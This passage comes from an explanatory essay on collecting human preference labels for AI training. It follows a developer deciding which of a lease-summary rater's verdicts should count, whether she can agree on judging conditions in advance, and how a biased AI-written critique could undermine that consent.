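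| Keeps A and drops her rule | The vote stands, and she had misdescribed what she wants |
| Changes nothing | The conflict is unresolved, and he shouldn't pick a side for her |

In this case he hardly needs her to take back her vote, because the clause already shows that she was wrong about the notice period, and her rule shows that it mattered to her.

The standard is more useful for the nine long summaries, since there is no false belief for him to find. If she says that she was choosing by length and wishes she hadn't, he can discount those votes. He should also show her some pairs in which she followed her own rule, to see whether she changes those too. And he should ask again after a few weeks, because she may decide that the longer summaries were easier to follow and that she was right to pick them.

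### Agreeing beforehand which verdicts will count

If the rater might take back either verdict depending on when the developer asks, then before she sees any summaries, he could ask her which judging conditions should count. The options could include a two-minute skim, a reading with the relevant clause beside the summary, a reading with an AI system's critique, and a second look the next day.

Before she votes, she might say that on questions of fact, he should use the verdict she gives with the clause in front of her. On tone, she wants her first impression to count, because tenants will skim the summary just as she does.

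| | Two-minute skim | With the clause | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A or B | A | **B** | B |
| Warm or dry, with the same facts | **Warm** | Dry | Dry |

The verdicts in bold are the ones the rater agreed to count as hers. On the first pair that is B, so her vote for A was a mistake by the procedure she chose. On the second pair it is her naive verdict, even though she reversed it as soon as she had more time and information. A developer who treated every informed verdict as correct would have recorded the dry summary as her preference on that pair.

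Under this arrangement, she has authorised him to overrule some of her votes, which he can't claim if he chooses the conditions himself. It also settles the conditions before he sees any votes, which guards against the circular reasoning described earlier.

Her consent doesn't make the procedure sound. Suppose she agrees that her verdict after reading a critique should count, expecting the critique to be fair, but the system that writes it usually finds more fault with friendly summaries. Or the critique may open with a recommendation that anchors her. Her agreement corrects neither problem, and she may not know enough about AI critiques to ask about them. People can consent to poor procedures even when the description is short and plain. Half of the online participants in the study by Bayle and colleagues accepted the opposite of the menu rule, and those who accepted both versions had authorised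 contradictory procedures.

People can also agree to a procedure and then reject what it produces. In the original laboratory experiment, 90% of participants accepted the rule that would have given them the better of the two gambles in the example above. Suppose the lease rater agrees that her verdict with the clause should count, but after seeing the clause she insists that her first vote was right. The developer then has to decide whether to hold her to the agreement. If he does, he trains on a verdict she rejects. If he always lets her withdraw, the agreement adds nothing to asking her afterwards. He would do better to set that label aside and ask what she thinks went wrong, since she may have noticed a fault in the procedure.

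For questions of fact, he can check the procedure before he offers it to her by giving other raters summaries whose errors he already knows and counting how many they catch with the clause, with the critique and with neither. If the critique makes them miss more errors, he should take it off the list or tell her about the result before she agrees to it. He can't test tone this way, because there is no answer key for whether a warm summary is better than a dry one. Instead, he can tell her how each condition tends to change raters' votes, for example that most people like warm summaries less on a second reading, and let her decide whether that is a reason to count the second reading or to ignore it.
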